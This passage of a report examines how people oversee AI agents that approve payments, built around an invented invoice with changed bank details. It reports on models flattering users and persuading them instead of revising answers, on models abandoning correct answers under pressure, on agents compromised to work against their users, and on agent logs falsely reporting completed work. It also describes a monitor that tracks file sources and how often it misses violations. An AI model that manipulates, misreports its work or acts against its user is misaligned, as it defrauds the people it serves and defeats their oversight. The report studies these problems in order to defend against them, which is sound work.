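A general warning doesn't single out any item, but it can reduce trust in accurate items too. *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation* (2022) cites research in which a general warning about misleading information made people rate both true and false headlines as less accurate. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" above every request might similarly lower confidence in both genuine and forged invoices. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* describes evidence that specific labels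 reduce belief in false news more than general warnings do.

A warning can also lose its effect while the claim stays familiar. The same paper cites a 2018 experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand in which people who had seen a false headline labelled "disputed" later found it more accurate when they saw it again without the label. By analogy, an approver who sees account 4471 marked as unchecked on Monday might find the number familiar on Friday, when it appears unmarked on a second invoice. None of these studies tested account numbers, but keeping the mark until someone completes the check would be an easy precaution.

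Results conflict on whether warnings should include an explanation. In *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023), an exploratory study of headlines about Covid-19, participants rated false headlines as slightly more accurate when the warning came with an explanation than when it stood alone. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it could easily be chance. By contrast, in a study described in the 2021 paper, adding invented detail to a warning attributed to machine learning helped people detect false news, though they reported less trust in the system. These findings give no basis for a rule about explanations on payment screens.

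A reassuring label can be accurate and still mislead. The padlock in a web browser indicates that the connection is encrypted and that the site holds a valid certificate for the address in the bar. It does not show that the site is honest, because a fraudster can register a lookalike address and obtain a certificate for it, and the padlock will then appear on the fraudulent site. "Supplier verified" has the same weakness in the Norden case, where the check established only that the company's name is on a list.

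### Asking the agent whether it checked

An approver who doubts the summary may ask the agent, "Did you verify this?" A study of management consultants suggests that the reply could make matters worse. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh, MIT Sloan School of Management) describes 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which brand of a fictitious clothing company deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model first supplied more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, the model added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a widening mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to rapport with the user, but it did not change its conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that such unrequested data and analyses could lead users to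 override their own expert judgement.

The blogger Stephen Downes points out that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily wrong when it kept to its recommendation. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The figures may count different groups, since Walsh's 72 are those who tried to validate the model's output. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of what the model wrote, so the results describe the model's replies better than their effect.

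Newer models sometimes do the opposite and abandon correct answers. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer with two fixed replies, each in a separate continuation of the conversation. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were correct before and after each challenge.

| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
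|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Neither reply contained any information about the right answer. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 dropped 72 of its 133 correct answers and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable under that question but dropped 93 of 131 correct answers when told it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro changed little under either challenge, so not all models are this unstable. All four models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

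*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) put models under longer pressure, in branching conversations designed to make them withdraw a claim, and every model gave way. Some newer models resisted appeals to the relationship with the user, which had worked on earlier models, but they still gave way to challenges about knowledge and about the argument itself. The test adapted its challenges to each model's replies, so the results show that a persistent questioner can make a model withdraw a claim, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user would.

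The agent's reply to "Did you verify this?" may therefore depend on the model and on how the approver phrases the doubt. If the agent wrongly defends an unsound claim, the company may lose 48,600 euros, whereas wrongly withdrawing a sound one only leads to an unnecessary phone call. The agent could also give a true answer that doesn't help, such as "Yes, the account number matches in both documents."

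When challenged on mathematics questions, Saadat and Nemzer's models could only produce more text, because they had no tools. An approver who wants to know whether an agent compared an account number with the supplier record is asking about a past event, and can check a log kept by other software without relying on the agent. Walsh accordingly advises people to check facts outside the chat. Walsh also recommends using a second AI system to criticise the first, which is less reassuring, because incomplete tool wording misled the checking models in Jeffries's archive study.

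### From rated answers to released payments

Approvers differ from these participants most obviously in having more to lose. Steyvers and colleagues paid people five or eight dollars and Ding and colleagues paid two, and no participant had to account for a missing 48,600 euros. Higher stakes may make approvers more careful, but the final study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that they do not remove the influence of presentation altogether. In that study, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. However, donors know they are giving up their own money, while an approver who releases a diverted payment believes it is going to the supplier.

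Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power of AI in experiments has not carried over to the real world. He discusses political persuasion, where voters already hold opinions and hear many competing messages. An approver usually has no prior opinion about account 4471 and may hear about it only from the agent, so approving a payment is more like the experiments than voting is.

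Expertise probably offers less protection than it seems to. Most participants who judged academic answers lacked specialised knowledge of the subject, whereas an accountant knows what a normal invoice looks like and might notice an odd price or a missing order number. But an accountant can't tell from training or experience who holds a newly supplied bank account. Until someone checks an outside record, the accountant depends on the text for that claim as much as the participants did.

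The main thing the experiments left out is the option to consult an outside source. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, so their results describe what people believe when they have only the text. An approver can also phone someone to check. Presentation matters most for payments if it affects whether the approver makes that call, which these experiments did not measure. The nearest figure comes from Ding's study, where participants checked one in ten cited answers and checking took only a mouse movement. A callback takes much longer, but an approver also has a much better reason to make one.

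Laboratory participants also saw wrong answers far more often than approvers see fraud. The models in Steyvers's experiments answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so participants were often right to be sceptical. An approver may see hundreds of genuine requests for each forged one, and each payment released without a problem gives them another reason to trust the words "Bank details confirmed". The experiments lasted ten or forty questions, which is too short to show how months of mostly genuine requests affect an approver's caution.

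## Experiments with people who review and approve agent actions

Deciding whether an agent may act is a different task from rating a chatbot's answer. In 2026, several research groups tested people on this task or similar ones. Some participants approved or refused an agent's next action, some worked with an agent that was secretly acting against them, and some judged whether an agent had completed a task correctly.

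### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked them to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. The scenarios involved email and calendar work, cloud documents and procurement. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in all, and half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. Others depended on earlier steps, such as a request to send raw invoice rows to an auditor who should receive only totals.

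Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the effect of the pending action.

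| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
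| Same facts, organised by effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The first column of results shows the unsafe approval rate, and the second shows the legitimate approval rate. Both are necessary because a screen that made people refuse everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero. Volunteers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests and 7 fewer legitimate ones with the last screen than with the first.

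Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The first two screens did not show the restriction on the action, so it is unsurprising that volunteers often missed violations of it. But decisions took about twice as long with the two fuller screens as with the short description, and volunteers rated the work as much more demanding.

Comparing the full log with the organised display is especially interesting for a designer because the two screens contain the same facts. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability according to their model, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so organising the display may have made no difference. They describe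 their analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it, that is, publicly commit to it before seeing the data.

The two earlier falls, of 11.7 and 10.8 points, need similar caution. Neither is larger than the uncertainty in the last step, whose interval extends about 12 points on either side of the estimate, and each comes from comparing two groups of 20 people. The combined fall over the first three screens, from 55.0% to 32.5%, is more reliable.

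### The design behind the organised display

Hossain and colleagues built the fourth screen on four principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so that the approver does not have to rely on memory.
2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, the file and the recipient come from a record of what will run, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
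3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement describes what the action would do in the light of the earlier steps. In the auditor case, it says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It does not call this a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Each statement links to the recorded events that support it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

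The statements come from a monitor, a separate program that records the agent's commands and their effects and never reads the agent's account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor works out the file's ancestry, the set of sources it may contain, by this rule:

> ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ … ∪ ancestry of input k

The new file inherits all the sources of everything that went into it. If the agent reads both the totals and the raw rows before writing a report, the monitor lists both as sources, even if the agent used only the totals. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps sensitive sources from dropping out of the record. Before an important action, the monitor compares the recorded sources with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing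 evidence does not count as a pass.

The same method, applied to the Norden invoice, would trace the account ending in 4471 to a single incoming email. This would show who supplied the number, information the agent lost at the extraction step, but it would not establish who owns the account.

In a test without volunteers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. Tracing where files came from mattered most for violations that depended on earlier steps. The full monitor found 69 of 80 of these, compared with 48 when the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, and 51 when the record of the agent's actions had gaps. A company that logs only some of its agent's tools should therefore expect worse results.

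The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself. With one small open model as the agent, this cut the runs with an unsafe action from 52 of 120 to 6, and with another from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. These were scripted tests on a small set of attack types, but they suggest that software should stop the violations it can recognise and leave the doubtful cases to a person.

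The organised display helped with some violations but not with those that depended on a chain of steps. For these, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the log and seven of 30 with the organised display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a chain of files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

### Working with an agent that has been turned

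*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who were busy using agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking transport, whereas the volunteers in the previous experiment knew that their job was to approve or refuse. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task so that it worked against its user. Each participant did three of nine tasks and then answered whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. The researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

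Each participant also received one of three security notices. Some saw a static notice at the start. Others saw a reminder beside every reply from the agent. The rest got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed until they acknowledged it.

| Notice | Noticed something | Group size in the table of results | Group size in the description of the method |
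|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 183 | 101 |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 60 | 103 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 60 | 99 |

Both sets of group sizes add up to 303, but they conflict, and the paper does not explain why. The paper describes its rates as shares of participants, but they look like shares of tasks, because it reports that 85 people (28% of participants) noticed an attack, while the overall rate in its results is 14.1%. With either set of group sizes, chance could easily explain the gap between the reminder and the alert, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the static notice and the other two.

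The interrupting alert gave participants more help than most approvers could expect, because real software would first have to detect that the output was suspicious. Yet in about three quarters of the answers after an alert, participants said nothing had seemed unusual. Correct descriptions of the problem were rarer, at 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert.

The alert helped most when participants could check the output easily. With cover letters, the rate of noticing was 6.3% under the static notice and 40% under the alert, and with web searches it was 9.8% and 50%. The gains were smaller with email, at 9.3% and 15%, and with transport bookings, at 7.9% and 15%. If 60 people saw the alert, as the table of results indicates, about 20 of them did each task, so 15% is roughly three people. Still, Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A reader can see at a glance that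 a letter looks odd, but judging whether an email is authentic takes work. Checking a new bank account also takes work, so an alert about one would probably be more useful if it also displayed the supplier's telephone number on file.

Warnings also reassured some participants who still missed the attack. Those given the reminder or the alert often reported that their trust in AI systems had grown, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, participants who missed the attack rated the session 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed it. If a company judges an approval screen by how much approvers like it, the highest ratings could therefore come from the approvers who miss the most attacks.

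Participants' confidence in their ability to notice problems did not predict whether they noticed any (8.9% among the less confident, 8.0% among the more confident). Participants who trusted the agent less during a task noticed problems more often (23.2% versus 7.0%). But they reported their trust and what they had noticed in the same questionnaire, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice it.

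Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which participants with technical expertise noticed less than others under all three notices. With the static notice, the rates were 6.8% for those with technical expertise and 9.6% for the others. The differences are small, and technical expertise differs from experience with payments. Although 53 participants worked in business or finance, the paper gives no separate results for them, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for finance experts.

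Every task in this study contained an attack, so the results have no equivalent of the legitimate approval rate. A notice that made people suspicious of everything would therefore have scored well.

### A reasonable process taken as proof

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's finished work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and the second. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows a log of its steps beside a view of the browser.

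In the first study, one participant used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it. The browser, on the same display, showed only two. It was a better source than the log, but nothing in the log gave the participant a reason to check it.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed. Reviewers could similarly miss a likely value that an agent has used to fill a gap in an invoice.

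In the second study, the researchers summarised finished tasks in three formats and asked participants whether the agent's answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so easier tasks may account for part of the difference.

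Half of the participants justified accepting at least one wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence supporting it.

The agent's process in the Norden case is also reasonable, and a careful clerk might take the same steps in the same order. An approver who reviews those steps will find nothing wrong, because the fault is a missing step. Removing the process from the screen doesn't solve the problem either. Some participants felt lost without it, and they went back to the full log more often with the checklist than with either of the other formats.

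The third study therefore combined the checklist with the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with the old display and half with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Size of the difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to judge, when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
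| Confidence in wrong answers that participants accepted, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers. With the new display, people found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident in their judgement when they missed one. The results for speed and confidence are tentative because the intervals are wide. Participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

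The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers added these marks by hand based on the agent's own log, so a requirement received a tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if this was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". However, the new display also added highlights, links and a list of assumptions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the ticks.

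Many participants also checked the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots but missed an error elsewhere. An approver who checks only that the account numbers in Norden's email and invoice match would miss an error elsewhere in the same way.

A newer experiment with programmers had similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that still passed the available tests, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

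In interviews before that experiment, one person recalled that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Payment approvers may wait a long time for a similar discovery, because a diverted payment leaves the bank normally and the first sign of a problem may be a reminder from the real Norden that its invoice is overdue.

### Facts, reassurance and the reviewer's task

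In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the organised display refused about three quarters of unsafe requests. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants given the strongest notice spotted something in only a quarter of cases. These figures measure different things, but the difference in tasks probably matters too. Hossain's volunteers had to decide on each action and, with the fuller screens, could compare it with a written restriction. Li's participants had a job to finish, and the researchers had avoided telling them to look for attacks. An approver's official role resembles the volunteers' task, but an approver with a long queue and a payment deadline may behave more like Li's participants.

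Specific facts tended to help reviewers. Unsafe approvals fell as Hossain and colleagues added the exact command, the restriction and the history. Participants in the checklist study particularly liked seeing what the agent had assumed and what it had failed to find. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI assistant helped people check factual claims that the AI was unsure about. Showing people only the evidence and search results improved their accuracy when the AI was right and hardly changed it when the AI was wrong (the rates with and without help were 64.0% and 61.5%, not necessarily in that order). Other forms of help led people to rely on the AI too much, so losses when it was wrong cancelled out the gains when it was right.

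That result differs somewhat from the 2023 experiment in which retrieved passages made people confident even when they judged wrongly. Evidence can raise confidence without reducing accuracy. Its source also matters. A log entry recording that account 4471 came from an incoming email helps an approver, but a copy of a forged bank letter does not.

Reassuring information often misled people or made them overconfident, including security alerts that seemed to show a system was safe, logs that described a sensible process, and ticks that repeated the agent's claims. This is the best reason from these studies to be careful with the words "verified" and "confirmed".

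People may still approve a bad request even when nothing in the prompt reassures them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day on which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately, another relied on an AI model to review the actions, and a third wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about certain kinds of action. The prompts described each action without recommending approval.

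The people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than those who approved each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), even though they received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. The groups differed in several ways, so the study does not establish why the rule writers did worse. It does show that giving people fewer prompts, in neutral language, is not enough to make them refuse unwanted actions.

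### Finance staff, real payments and false labels

None of these studies tested finance staff as a group, so they do not show whether experience makes accountants more alert to changed bank details or only quicker to approve familiar suppliers.

No study involved real payments either. Hossain and colleagues included procurement scenarios, but no money moved, and their volunteers had no supplier to call. Half of the requests were unsafe, and the researchers warn that approvers who rarely see a violation may start approving out of habit. Their reviewers were people, whereas Kodathala and colleagues used scripted programs and language models as approvers.

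The unsafe requests in that study also differed from the Norden payment. Each one broke a restriction that the user had set, so a volunteer with the full log could identify it from the facts on the screen. Of the three questions behind an approval, these requests mostly raised the question of authority, whereas the Norden payment raises the question of truth. An approver cannot answer that question from the agent's own records, however they are arranged. A screen built from those records can at most show that the answer is missing and that the approver needs to look elsewhere.

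None of the studies isolated the effect of a deliberately false "verified" label. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had false ticks on some of their screens, but they changed too much else at the same time. Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers only correct statements, although their monitor missed seven of 120 violations in its own test. When a monitor misses a violation, an approver would see a reassuring screen and have little reason to open the supporting evidence. The researchers call for a study that deliberately presents wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether reviewers catch them. For payments, the important result would be how many approvers still call the supplier after reading a false "Bank details confirmed".

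## What payment records and payee checks show

Records of companies' losses to changed bank details show roughly how much was lost and sometimes which check failed. In the experiments, no participant lost a company's money to a false "Bank details confirmed". Most of the loss figures concern business email compromise. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, criminals often carry out this fraud by breaking into a genuine business email account and using it to obtain a transfer of funds.

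### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online fraud, received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses totaled $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Complaints rose by 16% from 2024 and losses by 10%. Business email compromise accounted for 2.5% of all complaints but 15% of all losses, and only investment fraud cost more.

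The figures count complaints that people chose to file. FBI analysts give each complaint one crime type and adjust the reported loss. The FBI removes duplicate losses where it can, but it cannot add losses that companies did not report. The total also includes losses of people who were not paying a supplier. In one case from August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to an account named in an email that impersonated their lawyers.

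The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US society for corporate treasury and finance staff, surveyed 465 treasury practitioners in January 2026 (AFP, 2026). Of their organisations, 76% had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, a figure that includes organisations that caught every forged invoice before paying it. AFP also reports that business email compromise affected 74% of organisations, but it is unclear whether this means all those surveyed or only those that had experienced payments fraud. A chart in the same report that compares types of attack covers only the second group. If the 74% does too, business email compromise affected about 56% of all the organisations surveyed.

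Among organisations that had experienced payments fraud, 33% reported manipulated transfer instructions and 26% reported invoice fraud. These narrower figures are closer to the Norden case. AFP's loss figures are less useful here because they include losses from forged and stolen cheques, and cheques remain the most common target. They show that 48% of affected organisations with revenue under $1 billion lost money, as did 66% of larger ones.

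In Britain, by contrast, losses from invoice and mandate scams and from CEO fraud fell to record lows in 2025, according to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks. In a mandate scam, the criminal persuades a payer to change the bank details for an existing payee, as in the Norden email. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to the banks' investment in fraud prevention, which is plausible, but it has an interest in crediting the banks it represents.

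None of these sources gives the number of fraudulent requests that reached an approver or the number the approver refused, so a reader can't use them to calculate an unsafe approval rate or tell whether an approval screen made a difference.

### Fraud that passed the usual steps

In one case described by an AFP respondent, a scammer took over an important supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and somebody entered the new account in the system before the treasury department could confirm it. Checking the sender's address would not have revealed the fraud, because the invoices came from the supplier's real address.

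In another case, the accounts-payable team called the number in the email before accepting new bank details. The company avoided a loss through two accidents. Its system failed to update the details correctly, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. The company spoke to its real business partner only after that. Anyone who read the file after the first call would have found a note that the team had confirmed the account by telephone.

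In a third case, the evidence of fraud came from outside the email. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to business email compromise. The FBI already knew the receiving account, because a month earlier a Missouri home buyer had received instructions to send over $1.3 million to it. The receiving bank, which had frozen the account, asked the city's bank whether the wire instructions were valid. They were fraudulent, and the city's bank issued a recall for the $6 million.

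The owner of that account was another fraud victim, and criminals had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Knowing who holds an account may therefore reveal little about who will end up with the money.

Recalls often come too late. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion of attempted theft in 3,900 incidents of several kinds, and froze 58% of the money. That rate covers only incidents the team acted on, so it probably overstates the chance of recovering a payment when the company discovers the problem months later.

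### What each check establishes

Companies already use several checks that could justify labelling a claim "verified". These checks compare different things, and passing one does not count as passing another.

| Check | What it compares | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-order match | The invoice with the buyer's own order | The buyer ordered these items at this price | Who sent the invoice and who holds the account |
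| Supplier-list match | The name or registration number on the invoice with the supplier record | The buyer has a supplier with these details | Whether that supplier sent the invoice |
| Callback | The new account number with the answer from a contact already on file | Someone at that contact confirmed the account | Whether that person knew, and whether the buyer owes the money |
| Payee check | The payee name in the payment with the name on the receiving account | The account holder has that name or a similar one | Whether the holder is the supplier, and whether the buyer owes the money |
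| Second approver | Whatever the second person looks at | Another authorised person agreed | Anything that neither person checked |

Even a three-way match doesn't check the supplier's bank account. A supplier-list match can check it if the software compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier record. That comparison would fail in the Norden case, but it would also fail whenever a genuine supplier changes banks. A failed comparison shows that the account is new, and somebody then has to find out why.

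A callback is the usual way to find out. In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations said they had a control for calling an authorised contact at a number from official records. It was the highest rated of the eight measures in the survey, with 63% calling it very effective and another 31% effective. Senior sign-off for large payments was equally common, and 52% called it very effective. These ratings are opinions, and AFP did not compare losses between companies that called and companies that didn't. Having the control also doesn't mean that staff use it every time, as the call to the number in the email shows.

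A callback is reliable only if the number on file is correct. If a thief persuades the buyer to update Norden's telephone number and sends a new bank account a month later, the buyer will follow its procedure and call the thief. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advises companies to verify changes to contact information as well as bank details. Passcodes known only to the two parties could also help if they are never sent by email, but only 42% of AFP's respondents used them for wire transfers.

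The same FBI notice suggests having two people approve transfers, which makes it harder for a dishonest or careless employee to send money alone. But if both approvers read the same agent-written summary, the second approval adds no evidence about the account. It may even increase the risk if each approver assumes the other has called Norden.

### Why auditors care who supplied the evidence

Auditors face a similar problem when a company's managers supply the documents meant to support its accounts. The US standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence obtained only from inside it. It also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above copies. The international standard, ISA 500, is similar.

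Whoever would benefit from a false claim should not also control the evidence for it. Managers may want profits to look higher than they are, so auditors look for evidence outside the company. In the Norden case, the sender would benefit from a false account number, so the buyer's own supplier record counts as independent even though it is internal. If an approver worried instead that a colleague had altered that record, it would no longer be good enough.

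The person who confirms the account also needs to be knowledgeable. A receptionist who answers Norden's real telephone number is independent of the thief but may not know where the company banks. The caller also learns more by asking Norden to state its account number than by reading out the number ending in 4471 and asking whether it is right, since a busy employee could easily say yes.

When auditors ask an outside party to confirm a fact, the international standard ISA 505 requires them to keep control of the exchange. They must make sure the request is properly addressed and the reply comes directly to them. A company that relies on Norden's email to decide whom to call has given up that control. ISA 505 governs audits of financial statements, not the approval of single payments, but the principle applies equally well to the evidence for a bank account.

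### How payee checks work

A payee check uses the records of the receiving bank, which neither the sender nor the agent normally controls. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) describes the procedure from the receiving side. The payer's bank sends the name the payer entered, and PKO compares it with the account holder's name in its records. PKO answers "match", "no match", or "close match", which covers small differences such as punctuation or a different legal suffix. With a close match, it also returns the account holder's full name. The payer remains responsible for the decision.

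If the agent enters "Norden Packaging" as the payee but uses a thief's account held in another name, the bank should report a mismatch. That mismatch would be stronger evidence than anything in the Norden summary.

The name used in a payee check has to come from the buyer's records. Suppose a thief's email says, "Please pay our receivables partner, Baltic Trade Services," and gives an account that really is in that name. If the agent copies the name and account into the payment, the bank will correctly report a match, but it will have compared only details that the thief supplied.

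A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one fraudulent change of bank details for every 100 genuine ones, and 90% of genuine changes produce a match. The odds of fraud after a match are:

> odds after a match = odds before × (share of frauds that match ÷ share of genuine changes that match)

If the buyer takes the name from its supplier record, perhaps only 5% of frauds will match, and the odds of fraud after a match fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,800. If the thief supplies the name as well, all the frauds may match, and the odds rise to 1 in 90. The second match gives the approver no reason for reassurance, although the screen would display the same word in both cases.

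The approver needs to know that the account belongs to a company called Norden Packaging, that this company is the buyer's supplier, and that the buyer owes it 48,600 euros. A match from the payee check supports only the first claim. A fraudster might register a company with a similar name and open an account for it, which would produce a match or a close match. The real Norden could also send the same invoice twice, by mistake or deliberately, and the check would pass both times because the bank has no record of what the buyer ordered, received or already paid. The purchase order, the goods receipt and the payment history are evidence of whether the buyer owes the money.

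### Published results of payee checks

Payee checks are now common. The Payment Systems Regulator says that Britain's service, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of payments in Faster Payments, the country's main system for quick bank transfers, and that banks complete over two million checks a day. Australians used a similar service more than 150 million times in its first year, according to AP+'s *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026).

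The European Union's payee-check requirement took effect on 9 October 2025. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that the Latvian central bank's service had handled 57.4 million requests by the end of February 2026. In a survey that month, 68% of Latvia's population had noticed a payee check when making a transfer. Half of those people said a check had helped prevent an incorrect transfer by alerting them to a mismatch.

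That share is large, but it is self-reported, and the incorrect transfers people avoided can include typing errors as well as fraud. The survey covered the general population, whereas a company's agent copies account numbers from documents and probably makes fewer typing errors. The benefit for companies may therefore depend more on how well the check stops fraud, which the survey did not measure separately.

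The British results are no more conclusive. The PSR calls Confirmation of Payee a success in preventing fraud, but doesn't say how much fraud it prevented. Invoice and mandate scams fell years after the service was introduced in 2019. The fall also followed an October 2024 rule requiring payment firms to reimburse many fraud victims, giving those firms another reason to stop suspicious payments. Crediting payee checks with the fall would require separating their effect from the effects of that rule and the banks' other measures.

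Timing also complicates the comparison. The PSR explains that UK Finance dates a case by when the payment firm closed the claim, so a 2025 figure can include money that left an account in 2024. The PSR's own dashboard of reimbursed fraud excludes business transactions and international payments, so it would not include the Norden payment.

### Mismatches and checks that could not run

A payee check sometimes gives a warning about a genuine supplier. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists causes including trading names, shortened names and differences in how banks compare names. The check may also fail when one company collects payments for another, or when a bank looks only at the main account and not the sub-account beneath it. The association warns that frequent mismatches can lead clients to ignore later warnings.

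Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If, to use invented figures again, a company makes 10,000 payments a year and 3% of them produce a false mismatch, its approvers will see about 300 false warnings. A single real fraud would be one warning in 301. Any company can replace these figures with its own. Cleaning up supplier names should reduce the false warnings, and Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, advises consumers to update their lists of payees for the new system.

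What happens after the check depends on how the company sends its payments. *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, a guide from the international business payments company Convera, covers payments that clients upload in a file. Since 15 June 2026, Convera has checked each eligible euro payment in the file separately. Payments with the result "match", "close match" or "verification not possible" proceed automatically, with no action from the client.

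This is convenient for a file with hundreds of payments, but it means a check that could not run has the same effect as one that passed. If an agent later summarises the batch as "payee checks complete, no mismatches", that could be true even if several accounts went unchecked.

### The Bybit theft

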